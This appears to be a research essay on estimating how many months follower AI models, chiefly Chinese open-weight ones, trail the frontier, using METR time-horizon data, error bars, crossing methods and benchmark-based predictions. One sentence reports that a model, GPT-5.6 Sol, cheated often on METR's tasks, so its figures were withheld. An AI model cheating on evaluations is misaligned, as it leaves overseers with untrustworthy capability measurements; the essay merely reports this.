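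The fitted spline is close to a straight line except from 2 to 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is, on average, only a little harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that difficulty rises by a tenth of a point per doubling inside the flat stretch and by one point per doubling outside it. A tenfold increase in length is 3.3 doublings, so getting from 3 to 30 minutes takes a third of a point of ability, and from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3 points.

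### What the flat stretch does to the followers' gaps

Qwen2.5-72B has a horizon of 5 minutes and DeepSeek-V3 has one of 18, so both are inside the stretch. How much of each model's gap lies inside also depends on the leader's horizon. When Qwen2.5-72B came out, the leader was o1-preview at 22 minutes, so the whole gap of 2.1 doublings lies inside the stretch. When DeepSeek-V3 came out, the leader was o1 at 39 minutes, and about two thirds of the gap of 1.1 doublings lies inside. DeepSeek-R1-0528 (31 minutes) and o3 (92 minutes) are both above the stretch, so none of the gap between them does.

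Taken literally, this would mean that 5-minute and 22-minute tasks are almost equally hard. A small difference in ability could then produce most of Qwen2.5-72B's gap, which trend conversion turned into a lag of nearly a year.

However, one of Nguyen and Fithian's results favours METR. Their item-response model gives each AI an ability score, which does not have to be expressed in human time. When they rescaled the frontier AIs' scores to line up with the logarithms of METR's horizons, the two matched almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's horizons were closer to these scores than to the horizons from the same item-response model.

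This is because METR's straight line cannot follow the flat stretch. In the invented example, two models with true horizons of 3 and 30 minutes differ by only a third of a point of ability. A straight line fitted to the whole suite would put their horizons at perhaps 8 and 11 minutes, less than half a doubling apart. Both estimates would be wrong as human times, but the gap between them would roughly match the difference in ability.

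So the 2.1 doublings between Qwen2.5-72B and o1-preview are probably a real difference, about as large as 2.1 doublings would be elsewhere on METR's scale. But it is now doubtful that the first model handles 5-minute tasks and the second 22-minute tasks. METR's uncorrected horizons are better for trend conversion, because corrected ones would show the frontier advancing quickly through the flat stretch and then slowing down, and no single doubling time would fit.

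This extends the result beyond the data behind it, since the followers' horizons come from TH1.0 and the match was for frontier AIs on TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian also call the match a coincidence. It occurred because the flat stretch is short compared with the whole range and every task contributes to an AI's ability score, and it would not have held if the flat stretch had been longer.

### Errors at the long end

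The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks. Difficulty could level off again or climb more steeply. This matters for TH2, whose tasks are much longer.

In a March 2026 note for METR on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry examined another problem with the longest tasks in TH1.1. Human times are noisy, so the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. A task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a 10-hour task that somebody overestimated than a 40-hour task that somebody underestimated. A model that succeeds on such tasks gets a horizon that is too long.

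Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but hardly changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between Opus 4.6 and a model with a two-hour horizon would shrink from 2.6 doublings to 1.9, a reduction of nearly three months at 129 days per doubling. Barry warns against relying on the exact figure and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, counting every task over 8 hours as 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

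A few tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. Without the public tasks, its horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

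The noise and the RE-Bench tasks both lengthen the leader's horizon more than the follower's, because only the leader is near the end of the scale. A lead measured near the end is therefore more likely to be too long than too short.

### Whether capability has equal steps at all

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, a more basic objection that better statistics would not remove. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but one point on a benchmark need not represent the same gain in capability at every score. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to say 50% better. A claim about the size of the difference assumes that the score is proportional to what the test measures, and that this in turn is proportional to what one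 cares about. A much looser connection is enough to conclude that the higher scorer is probably better.

Lewis applies this to time horizons by plotting them against the plain share of METR's tasks that each model completes. The logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with that share, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points. The chart of horizons is therefore close to a chart of test scores with an exponential axis, and the exponential may reflect how long tasks take people more than how AI improves. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for that person, so steady gains in ability would look exponential when measured in human time.

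Measured in minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 (a horizon of 293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress before it. Trend conversion avoids this odd result because it counts doublings, which are equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Lewis's account of human time gives some reason to count that way, since doublings are the natural unit if each step in difficulty multiplies human time by a constant. This reasoning fails if stronger people worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

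Lewis also thinks that the task suite may distort the scale. The software atomic actions are single steps, while most HCAST tasks require many steps in a row, so small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a chain of twenty about 82% of the time, while a model that gets 98% right completes it 67% of the time. HCAST would then separate models more sharply than the atomic actions do, and steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved on to HCAST tasks. Lewis suggests that this could explain some or all of the apparent acceleration in 2024. If so, the short doubling times since then, and the short leads that trend conversion derives from them, partly result from the choice of tasks.

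The crossing method avoids most of this because it uses only the order of the models. Replacing every horizon with its logarithm, its square or any other quantity that rises whenever the horizon rises doesn't change which frontier model first matches the follower, so the lag stays the same. A flat stretch, a kink between two collections of tasks or an exponential axis cannot change the lag either, as long as the models stay in the same order.

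METR's June 2025 data allow a rough test because they also give each model's average score across the tasks. Using average scores instead of horizons leaves the lag unchanged for five of the six followers. The sixth, DeepSeek-V3, goes from a lag of 3.4 months to 6.2 because it narrowly beat the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on horizon but has a slightly lower average score (47.4% against 47.7%).

Drawing a line between frontier models softens the effect of such near-ties. It makes the lag depend on the scale again, but only between one release and the next. R1-0528's horizon falls between those of the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so its lag is between 5.7 and 7.2 months on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Trend conversion doesn't limit the effect of the scale in this way. However, a lag based on order measures only how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now,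 not how much more the leader can do.

### Gaps at 80% reliability

Which model is ahead can depend on the reliability level. The table compares each follower with the model that had the longest horizon at the time, at 50% and 80% reliability, and gives the lag by plain crossing at both levels. All figures come from METR's June 2025 data.

| Follower | Leader | Gap at 50% (doublings) | Gap at 80% (doublings) | Lag at 50% (months) | Lag at 80% (months) |
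|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | GPT-4o | 2.0 | 2.0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | o1-preview | 2.1 | 2.3 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | o3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 8.5 |

Followers are not generally further behind their leaders at 80% reliability than at 50%. DeepSeek-V3's gap is smaller at 80%, and the gaps for two others hardly change. R1-0528 stands out because its gap widens from 1.56 doublings at 50% to 2.44 at 80%. Its 80% horizon is also shorter than those of all three older DeepSeek models, though its 50% horizon is the longest of the four.

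The extra 0.88 doublings come entirely from the steepness of the fitted curves. The log odds of success are 0 at the 50% horizon and 1.39 at the 80% horizon. According to METR's fit, o3's log odds rise by 0.64 each time the task length halves, so it gets from one horizon to the other in 2.2 halvings. R1-0528's curve is flatter, at 0.45 per halving, and needs 3.1. In general, with b for steepness,

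gap at 80% = gap at 50% + 1.39 · (1/b_follower − 1/b_leader)

It therefore matters whether R1-0528's curve is really flatter than o3's. In METR's January 2026 article on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa explains that the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit short and long tasks independently, and a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Take the hypothetical model from earlier, with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26. Suppose it improves only on long tasks, and its best-fitting curve now has a 50% horizon of 150 minutes and a steepness of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Its 80% horizon falls to 22 minutes, even though it has not become worse at tasks of any length.

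Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on them, so a few careless failures flatten the whole curve. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Barry then tested whether estimating a separate steepness for each model improves predictions. For each model and task family, Barry fitted a wide range of curves without that family and used them to predict the missing results. The curve with a single steepness for all models predicted best on both measures of error, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures. The differences in steepness between models seem to be mostly noise, at least when estimated from a couple of hundred tasks.

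If every curve is equally steep, the last term in the formula is zero and the gap at 80% equals the gap at 50%. R1-0528 would then be about 1.5 doublings behind o3 at both levels. Some models may really be more erratic than others, but one pair of slopes from METR's data is weak evidence of that. The 50% gap is the safer figure to convert into months.

Jonas Moss argued in a February 2026 LessWrong critique, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. Moss fitted an item-response model and found that tasks taking humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task almost five times as long. An 80% horizon can therefore mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it passes 80% of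 all tasks, including the unusually hard ones. The second is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss got 21 minutes by the first definition and under one minute by the second. METR had reported 15 minutes.

Moss believed that METR was computing something like the first definition. METR's researchers replied that their curve is closer to the second, because it is fitted to all the tasks at each length, including hard ones. A Bayesian model by a statistician who works with METR also used the second definition and gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the level of the 80% horizons is unsettled. The dispute matters less for measuring one model's lead over another. In Moss's model the spread in difficulty is the same at every length, so switching definitions shortens every model's 80% horizon by the same factor and leaves the ratio between two models unchanged.

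### Running the follower twice

A follower that succeeds less often can also try more often. A short post on LessWrong makes this case for Chinese models, using TH1.0 data because TH1.1 had no Chinese model. If a model's chance of success on one run is p and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

By this formula, Chinese models needed only two runs to match the leading American model at the time in most of the post's comparisons. The exception was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking against Opus 4.5 at the 50% level. The Chinese models were so much cheaper that two runs still cost less than one run of the American model.

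The same calculation works for R1-0528 and o3. On a 92-minute task, where o3 succeeds half the time, R1-0528's fitted curve gives it a 33% chance of success. With two independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 55%. At o3's 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a second run would raise R1-0528's chance from 57% to 81%. A second attempt would therefore be enough to close a lead of six or seven months.

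Runs on the same task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian counted how many sets of runs by one AI on one task were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. If runs were independent and the fitted success probabilities were correct, about 60% of the sets would be unanimous, but 83% were. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, because the task needs something that the model cannot do.

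GPT-5's results show how much correlation between runs reduces the gain from a second attempt. A second run helps only on tasks where GPT-5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, which were about a third of those close to its horizon. If it has an even chance on each of those, a second run raises its success rate on them from 50% to 75%, and its rate on all tasks close to its horizon from 50% to about 58%. Independent runs would have raised that overall rate to 75%. If R1-0528's runs are as strongly correlated as GPT-5's, a second attempt at a 92-minute task would raise its success rate from 33% to about 40%, well below o3's 50%.

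A commenter on the post raised this objection, and its author checked METR's results for individual tasks and agreed that the method was flawed. On tasks that take people more than an hour, Kimi almost always failed beyond a certain length, while Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes succeeded. The author still expects extra runs to help on tasks that both models can do, which is reasonable, but most of the lead comes from other tasks.

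A second run that succeeds helps only if the user can tell which of the two runs succeeded. METR has a scoring program for every task, and using the formula means assuming that the user has one too. A programmer with thorough automatic tests nearly does. Someone who asked for a market analysis would have to read both versions and judge them, and picking one at random would bring the success rate back to that of a single run.

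The leader's users can also run their model twice. If the two models' curves are equally steep and their runs equally correlated, a second run lengthens both horizons by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change.

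## Which models have a measured horizon and which do not

The lags calculated so far use METR's June 2025 data, in which the newest follower model is DeepSeek-R1-0528. Since then METR has published a horizon for only one more Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. Measuring a lead requires the follower's horizon and a record of frontier horizons from the same task suite. For most pairs of models that people would want to compare in late 2026, either the follower's horizon or the frontier record is missing.

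### The record so far

METR keeps a dated log of the models it adds to its results page. These are the open-weight models in it:

| Model | Released | On METR's page from | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | TH1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, V3-0324 and R1-0528, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B | June 2024 to May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | TH1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | TH1.0 |
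| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | TH1.0 |

Seven of these eight models are Chinese, and the other, gpt-oss-120b, comes from OpenAI. Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon was published 13 days after the model was released. Qwen2-72B was more than a year old when METR published its horizon, and Alibaba had already replaced the model.

All eight figures come from TH1.0. When METR moved to TH1.1, it recalculated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, and the number of followers fell from 16 to 3. METR (2026) explained that some models were no longer available, that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and that others had been so far from the frontier at release that they were unlikely to change the estimated trend. Dropping these models makes sense if the aim is to estimate how fast the frontier grows, but it removes most of the followers that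 a lead has to be measured against.

The log adds eight models on TH1.1 between February and May 2026. All are closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so TH1.1 still has no results for a Chinese model.

METR's November 2026 update, on TH2, does not seem to have changed this. Kinniment and colleagues describe it as covering public models, which could include a Chinese one, but the model Faisal names is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about a work week. Nobody seems to have reported a TH2 horizon for a Chinese or open-weight model.

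Important open-weight releases in the year since Kimi K2 Thinking include DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, GLM-5.2 and later GLM 5.3 from Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, singles out GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as able to do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue. These are the followers whose lag matters most now, but none of them has a published METR horizon. Some American models have also lacked one. In May 2026, METR's page listed GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a horizon.

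### Kimi K2 Thinking's lag

METR put Kimi K2 Thinking's 50% horizon at about 58 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, so its lag is a fair estimate of how far behind China's best model was in November 2025.

In METR's later table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a TH1.0 horizon of 56 minutes, and o3 (April 2025) has a horizon of 94 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is two minutes shorter than Kimi's, so plain crossing skips it and stops at o3, which gives a lag of 6.7 months. If Kimi's horizon were three minutes shorter, plain crossing would stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and give a lag of 8.4 months.

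Drawing a line between the two frontier models removes most of this sensitivity. The line reaches 58 minutes at the end of February 2025, so the lag is 8.3 months. The 80% horizons support a similar lag, since Kimi's is 15 minutes, almost exactly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Trend conversion agrees if the doubling time comes from the right period. GPT-5 led when Kimi came out, with a TH1.0 horizon of 138 minutes, 1.25 doublings longer than Kimi's. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the frontier doubled about every 126 days. At that pace the gap equals 158 days, and adding the 91 days between the two releases gives 8.2 months. Using the general TH1.0 figure of 165 days per doubling gives 9.8 months.

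By the same line method, DeepSeek-R1-0528 was 6.8 months behind in May 2025. On these figures, the lag of China's best measured model grew by about a month and a half over the next half year. However, in May METR had measured models from only two Chinese developers, so it may have missed a better one. If so, the true lag in May was smaller and the increase since then was larger.

METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 173 minutes, on the same day it published Kimi's figure. This widened Kimi's gap to the leader from 1.25 doublings to 1.58, but Kimi's lag stayed the same.

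### Why so few followers have a figure

METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff and tends to prioritize evaluations that will be used to assess risks from autonomous AI. It also measures some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

gpt-oss-120b shows how this works in practice. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a summary of the advice METR gave on OpenAI's own risk assessment of the model. An open-weight model deserves some care before release, since its developer cannot withdraw it afterwards. For most followers the case is weaker. A model eight months behind can seldom do anything alarming that a measured model could not do already, so a group with few staff will presumably test the new leader first.

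Each evaluation is also slow. The thousand or so runs that METR launches for a model should take about a day, but in practice the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even TH1.1 as nearly saturated, so the staff who would evaluate followers have also had to design longer tasks for the strongest models.

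METR keeps most of its tasks private, so it can only test a model through a company that doesn't store what METR sends. METR deals directly with the developers of closed American models, but for a Chinese open-weight model it looks for another company that runs the model and sells access to it. It then has to check that this company's copy is stable and works correctly.

METR publishes a horizon only if the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, did not meet the second condition. METR (2026) ran it on TH1.1 but considers none of the resulting figures robust, mainly because the model cheated often.

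### How hosting and set-up distort a lag

An open-weight model can perform worse than its developer intended because of how a hosting company runs it, for example if the company's software has a bug. A small fault is hard to spot because the model still gives sensible answers and fails only a little more often. If the fault affects the follower, its measured horizon will be too short and the estimated lag too long. The frontier models on METR's list mostly avoid this problem because their own developers run them.

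Qwen2.5-72B, one of the six June 2025 models, clearly had hosting trouble. METR reached all six through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. METR allowed the two R1 models 8 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per run and the other four 2 million. It expected that a larger allowance would not have helped much, except for Qwen2.5-72B, which it could not test properly at a higher limit because the connection was too unreliable. That model's lag by crossing would have been almost eight months shorter with a few more seconds of horizon.

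Light elicitation, meaning little effort to get the best out of a model by adjusting its scaffold and instructions, has the same effect. METR spent one working day on each of the six models and made only slight changes to its own scaffold, Triframe, which it used for all of them. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sent METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. Developers of followers could offer the same help, but nothing in METR's account of the June 2025 tests suggests that they did.

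METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect gives a rough idea of how much the set-up can affect a measured horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 minutes in Inspect, about a third longer. Some of this gap may be chance, since the difference in the model's scores was not statistically significant.

If better hosting and a better scaffold had made Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon a third longer, or 77 minutes, its lag by the line method would be 7.3 months instead of 8.3. Its horizon would have to double, to 116 minutes, to bring the lag under four months. Poor set-up could therefore account for about a month of Kimi's lag, but probably not for most of it.

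Some differences in set-up favour the followers. They came out later than the frontier models they matched, and METR had changed its scaffolds in the meantime. DeepSeek-V3 ran in a later scaffold than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it beat by a quarter of a minute. If the newer scaffold was better, V3's win may be due more to the scaffold than to the model, and its lag of 3.4 months is too short. There has also been more time for METR's public tasks to enter a later model's training data, but METR has not reported evidence that any Chinese model trained on them. On balance, a follower's measured horizon is more likely to be too short than too long.

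### What a missing model does to a lead

If METR never measured the first frontier model to reach a given horizon, the crossing method stops at a later model, making the crossing date too late and the lag too short. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking has a horizon of 58 minutes, and the first measured frontier model above that is o3, from April 2025. OpenAI released o4-mini, which also has a horizon above 58 minutes, on the same day. If METR had measured neither, the method would have stopped at Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in late May, and Kimi's lag would have been 5.5 months instead of 6.7.

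With a line drawn between frontier models, a missing model can make the lag look longer or shorter than it is. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the line would run straight from o1 to o3 and reach 58 minutes in early February 2025. Kimi's lag would grow from 8.3 months to 9.1, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was below that line.

METR did not recalculate Grok 4's horizon for TH1.1, although under TH1.0 it was the longest for about four weeks in the summer of 2025, until GPT-5 came out. If a follower's TH1.1 horizon falls between o3's and Grok 4's, its lag is therefore counted from GPT-5 instead of Grok 4. This makes the lag too short, but only by about a month, because GPT-5 came out so soon after Grok 4.

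METR has no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, but this matters less for now because a follower several months behind matches an older frontier model, and its lag is measured from that model. If either new model did extend the frontier, the leader's full advantage can't be measured without its figure, and lag estimates will be distorted once a follower reaches that level.

Each horizon METR measures includes some luck, so the first model to pass a given length is more likely than most to be one that METR overrated. When METR tests many frontier models, one of them will probably get a lucky result and pass that length early, which lengthens the follower's measured lag. Chinese developers had fewer models measured and so fewer chances of a lucky result.

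If the trailing model has no measured horizon, its lag is unknown. Kimi K2 Thinking was about eight months behind in November 2025, but that is little evidence of how far behind Kimi K3 is. At the rate in METR's newest update, one doubling every 3.6 months, a developer that kept pace with the frontier for a year would have made its horizon about ten times as long. A developer that fell behind might have made its horizon only about five times as long.

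Kimi K2 Thinking's old horizon of 58 minutes still sets an upper limit on the lag. The frontier passed 58 minutes at the end of February 2025, so if the best Chinese model is at least as good as Kimi K2 Thinking, it is at most 21 months behind as of early December 2026. That limit is too loose to be of much use. People who read the latest Chinese point on METR's chart as the present state of Chinese AI mistake this limit for the actual lag, and their estimate grows by a month every month until METR tests another Chinese model.

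### Models that nobody outside has seen

METR's policy is to publish horizons only for public models, though it sometimes tests a model before release, as it did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It published o3's horizon on the day OpenAI released the model. Since an evaluation typically takes at least a week or two, OpenAI must have had something close to the final o3 for some time before the release.

A lag between release dates therefore differs from a lag between the dates when developers had the models. Let w be the number of months that a developer keeps a finished model before releasing it. Then

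lag in development = lag in release + w_leader − w_follower

If the leader held its model for four months to test for safety and prepare the launch, and the follower released its own after one month, Kimi's lag of 8.3 months by release date would be 11.3 months by completion date. The two lags would be the same if both held their models equally long, and the lag by completion date would be shorter if the follower held its model longer than the leader.

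Developers keep these waiting times mostly secret, so nobody can do this calculation for real models with any confidence. Followers that publish their weights have less reason to wait, because a model that trails the frontier quickly loses its appeal. The leader's lead is therefore probably larger than a comparison of released models suggests. This matters for whether one developer could pull away from the rest, because a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research while rivals cannot test it.

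### Predicting a horizon from other benchmarks

Other organisations test many of the models that METR does not, so one might estimate the missing horizons from their results. However, different models have results on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, address this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. They use an item-response model like Nguyen and Fithian's, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and each model gets one capability score.

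In February 2026 one forecaster used this index to predict METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published them. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks and refitted the index on ten benchmarks that test difficult reasoning or long tasks done with tools. The forecaster then regressed the logarithm of METR's horizon on the capability score for eight models from 2025 that METR had already measured, giving stronger models up to twice the weight of weaker ones. The fitted line matched the known horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well.

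The new models' horizons were harder to estimate because their developers had published few scores, mostly on different tests. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The regression nevertheless put Opus 4.6 far ahead, mainly because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The forecaster suspected that both companies had chosen to publish favorable scores, and settled on 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex. A poll of the forecaster's Twitter followers had given 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

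Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including a high one on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting the index lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although neither model had changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went ahead of both with a predicted horizon of 11 hours.

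METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours before the March correction. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, calls GPT-5.3-Codex's result in the same update a "regression". The near-tie that the forecaster expected did not appear. The first fit, which the forecaster had distrusted, ranked the two models correctly, while the refitted index put the wrong one ahead.

For Opus 4.6, the estimate of 8.7 hours is 0.74 doublings below METR's measured 14.5 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the TH1.1 rate at the time, that is an error of about three months of lead. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include 8.7 hours, so this single miss does not prove the method useless. But three months is a large error when the lag being measured is perhaps eight months.

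Predictions for Chinese models would probably be worse. In the February regression, Anthropic's models tended to fall slightly below their predicted horizons, and several of OpenAI's came out above theirs. A forecaster can correct for such patterns only if METR has measured other models from the same developer, and on TH1.1 it has measured none from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. A predicted horizon for DeepSeek V4 would also contain no new evidence about long software tasks, because it would be V4's scores on other benchmarks converted into hours. Any lag calculated from it would be a lag on those benchmarks.

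*WeirdML Time Horizons* builds horizons from a different set of tasks, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and uses a language model to predict how long each problem would take a person. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, two and a half times METR's original figure. If that factor were the same for every model, it would cancel when one horizon is divided by another.

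The difference is not constant, though. From o1-preview in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the WeirdML horizon rose from 6.2 to 14.5 hours, or 1.2 doublings. METR's TH1.0 horizon for the same two models rose from 22 to 138 minutes, or 2.6 doublings. Multiplying the WeirdML gap by METR's 165 days per doubling gives under seven months, but the models came out almost eleven months apart. A WeirdML horizon for a model that METR has skipped therefore has to be compared with the WeirdML horizons of earlier frontier models, not placed on METR's chart.

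## How uncertain a lead is once the error bars are included

Even when METR has measured both models on the same suite, the lead depends on two uncertain horizons. In METR's June 2025 data, o3's horizon is 92 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 46 to 169, and DeepSeek-R1-0528's is 31 minutes, with an interval from 13 to 64. If horizons double every 165 days, o3's lead is 8.5 months. If the errors in the two horizons are unrelated, a lead anywhere from two weeks to 16 months would also fit the data. The real range is probably narrower, because both models attempted the same tasks.

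### Combining two intervals

The arithmetic is easiest in doublings. The interval from 46 to 169 minutes looks lopsided around 92, but it is nearly even on a logarithmic scale:

| | Horizon (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm | Interval on the log scale | Half the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.2 | 6.53 | 5.53 to 7.40 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 31.2 | 4.96 | 3.71 to 6.00 | 1.15 |

The gap is 6.53 − 4.96, or 1.56 doublings after rounding. When two errors are independent, the error in the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

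√(0.94² + 1.15²) = 1.48

The gap is 1.56 doublings plus or minus 1.48, or from 0.08 to 3.05. At the low end, o3's horizon is 6% longer than R1-0528's, and at the high end it is eight times as long. With a doubling time of 165 days (5.4 months), the lead is between 0.5 and 16.5 months. Counting from the release dates adds 1.4 months to both ends of that range.

Comparing the opposite ends of the two intervals (46 minutes against 64, and 169 against 13) would give a wider range, from −0.5 to 3.7 doublings. That overstates the uncertainty, because both estimates are very unlikely to be that far off at once in opposite directions. For the same reason, the gap between two models can be distinguishable from zero even when their intervals overlap, as these do between 46 and 64 minutes.

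The lag is also uncertain under the crossing method. Interpolating between frontier models gives R1-0528 a lag of 6.8 months. The lag would be almost 12 months if the model's true horizon is 13 minutes, which the frontier reached at the start of June 2024, and two and a half months if it is 64 minutes. This range includes only the error in R1-0528's horizon and treats the frontier record as exact.

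### Both models attempted the same tasks

METR's intervals mostly reflect which tasks happened to be in the suite. If METR had written easier one-hour tasks, o3's and R1-0528's horizons would both have been longer, and the ratio between them might hardly have changed. Thomas Kwa made this point in METR's January 2026 article on the method's limits, though he expects comparisons between models to be only "a bit" more precise than single horizons.

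A paired resampling would measure how precise the estimated lead is. METR's usual procedure draws 79 task families at random, with repeats, and fits a curve to one model's results on them. The paired version would fit a curve for each model to the same draw and record the ratio of their horizons. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the ratios would be the confidence interval for the lead.

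Suppose, with invented numbers, that a draw with many easy tasks gives time horizons of 130 minutes for o3 and 46 minutes for R1-0528, and a draw with many hard tasks gives 66 and 21. The ratios are 2.8 and 3.1. Resampling each model separately can combine o3's easy draw with R1-0528's hard one, for a ratio of 6.2, or o3's hard draw with R1-0528's easy one, for a ratio of 1.4. Most of the spread in the unpaired range comes from mismatches like these.

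No one, including METR, seems to have published a paired interval for two AI models' horizons. Alexander Barry confirmed in a March 2026 note for METR that its software resamples separately for each model. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis includes paired intervals, but they compare ways of fitting the curve, with all 26 AIs pooled. The reanalysis uses METR's public run-by-run results for TH1.1, so anyone with some programming skill could compute a paired interval for two models in that data.

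Comparing scores task by task can show a difference that isn't apparent from separate error bars. METR tested GPT-4o in two software systems, and its time horizon intervals in Vivaria (4.2 to 18.1 minutes) and Inspect (2.8 to 12.4 minutes) overlap so much that the two results look indistinguishable. But when METR compared GPT-4o's scores on each task, the difference between the systems was statistically significant.

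Without a paired interval, one can only see how the range depends on the correlation between the two errors. Call it ρ. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. With e for half the width of each interval, the error in the gap is

√(e₁² + e₂² − 2 · ρ · e₁ · e₂)

| Correlation | Gap between o3 and R1-0528 (doublings) | In months, at 165 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
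| 0 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.6 | 2.7 to 14.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 to 2.3 | 4.7 to 12.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 2.1 | 5.7 to 11.2 |

METR's move from TH1.0 to TH1.1 gives a rough idea of which row is right. Its announcement lists horizons under both versions for five 2025 models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All five horizons rose, by between 0.1 and 0.6 doublings. The part of the rise common to all five doesn't affect the gaps between them. The ten pairwise gaps changed by about a quarter of a doubling on average, and by half a doubling at most.

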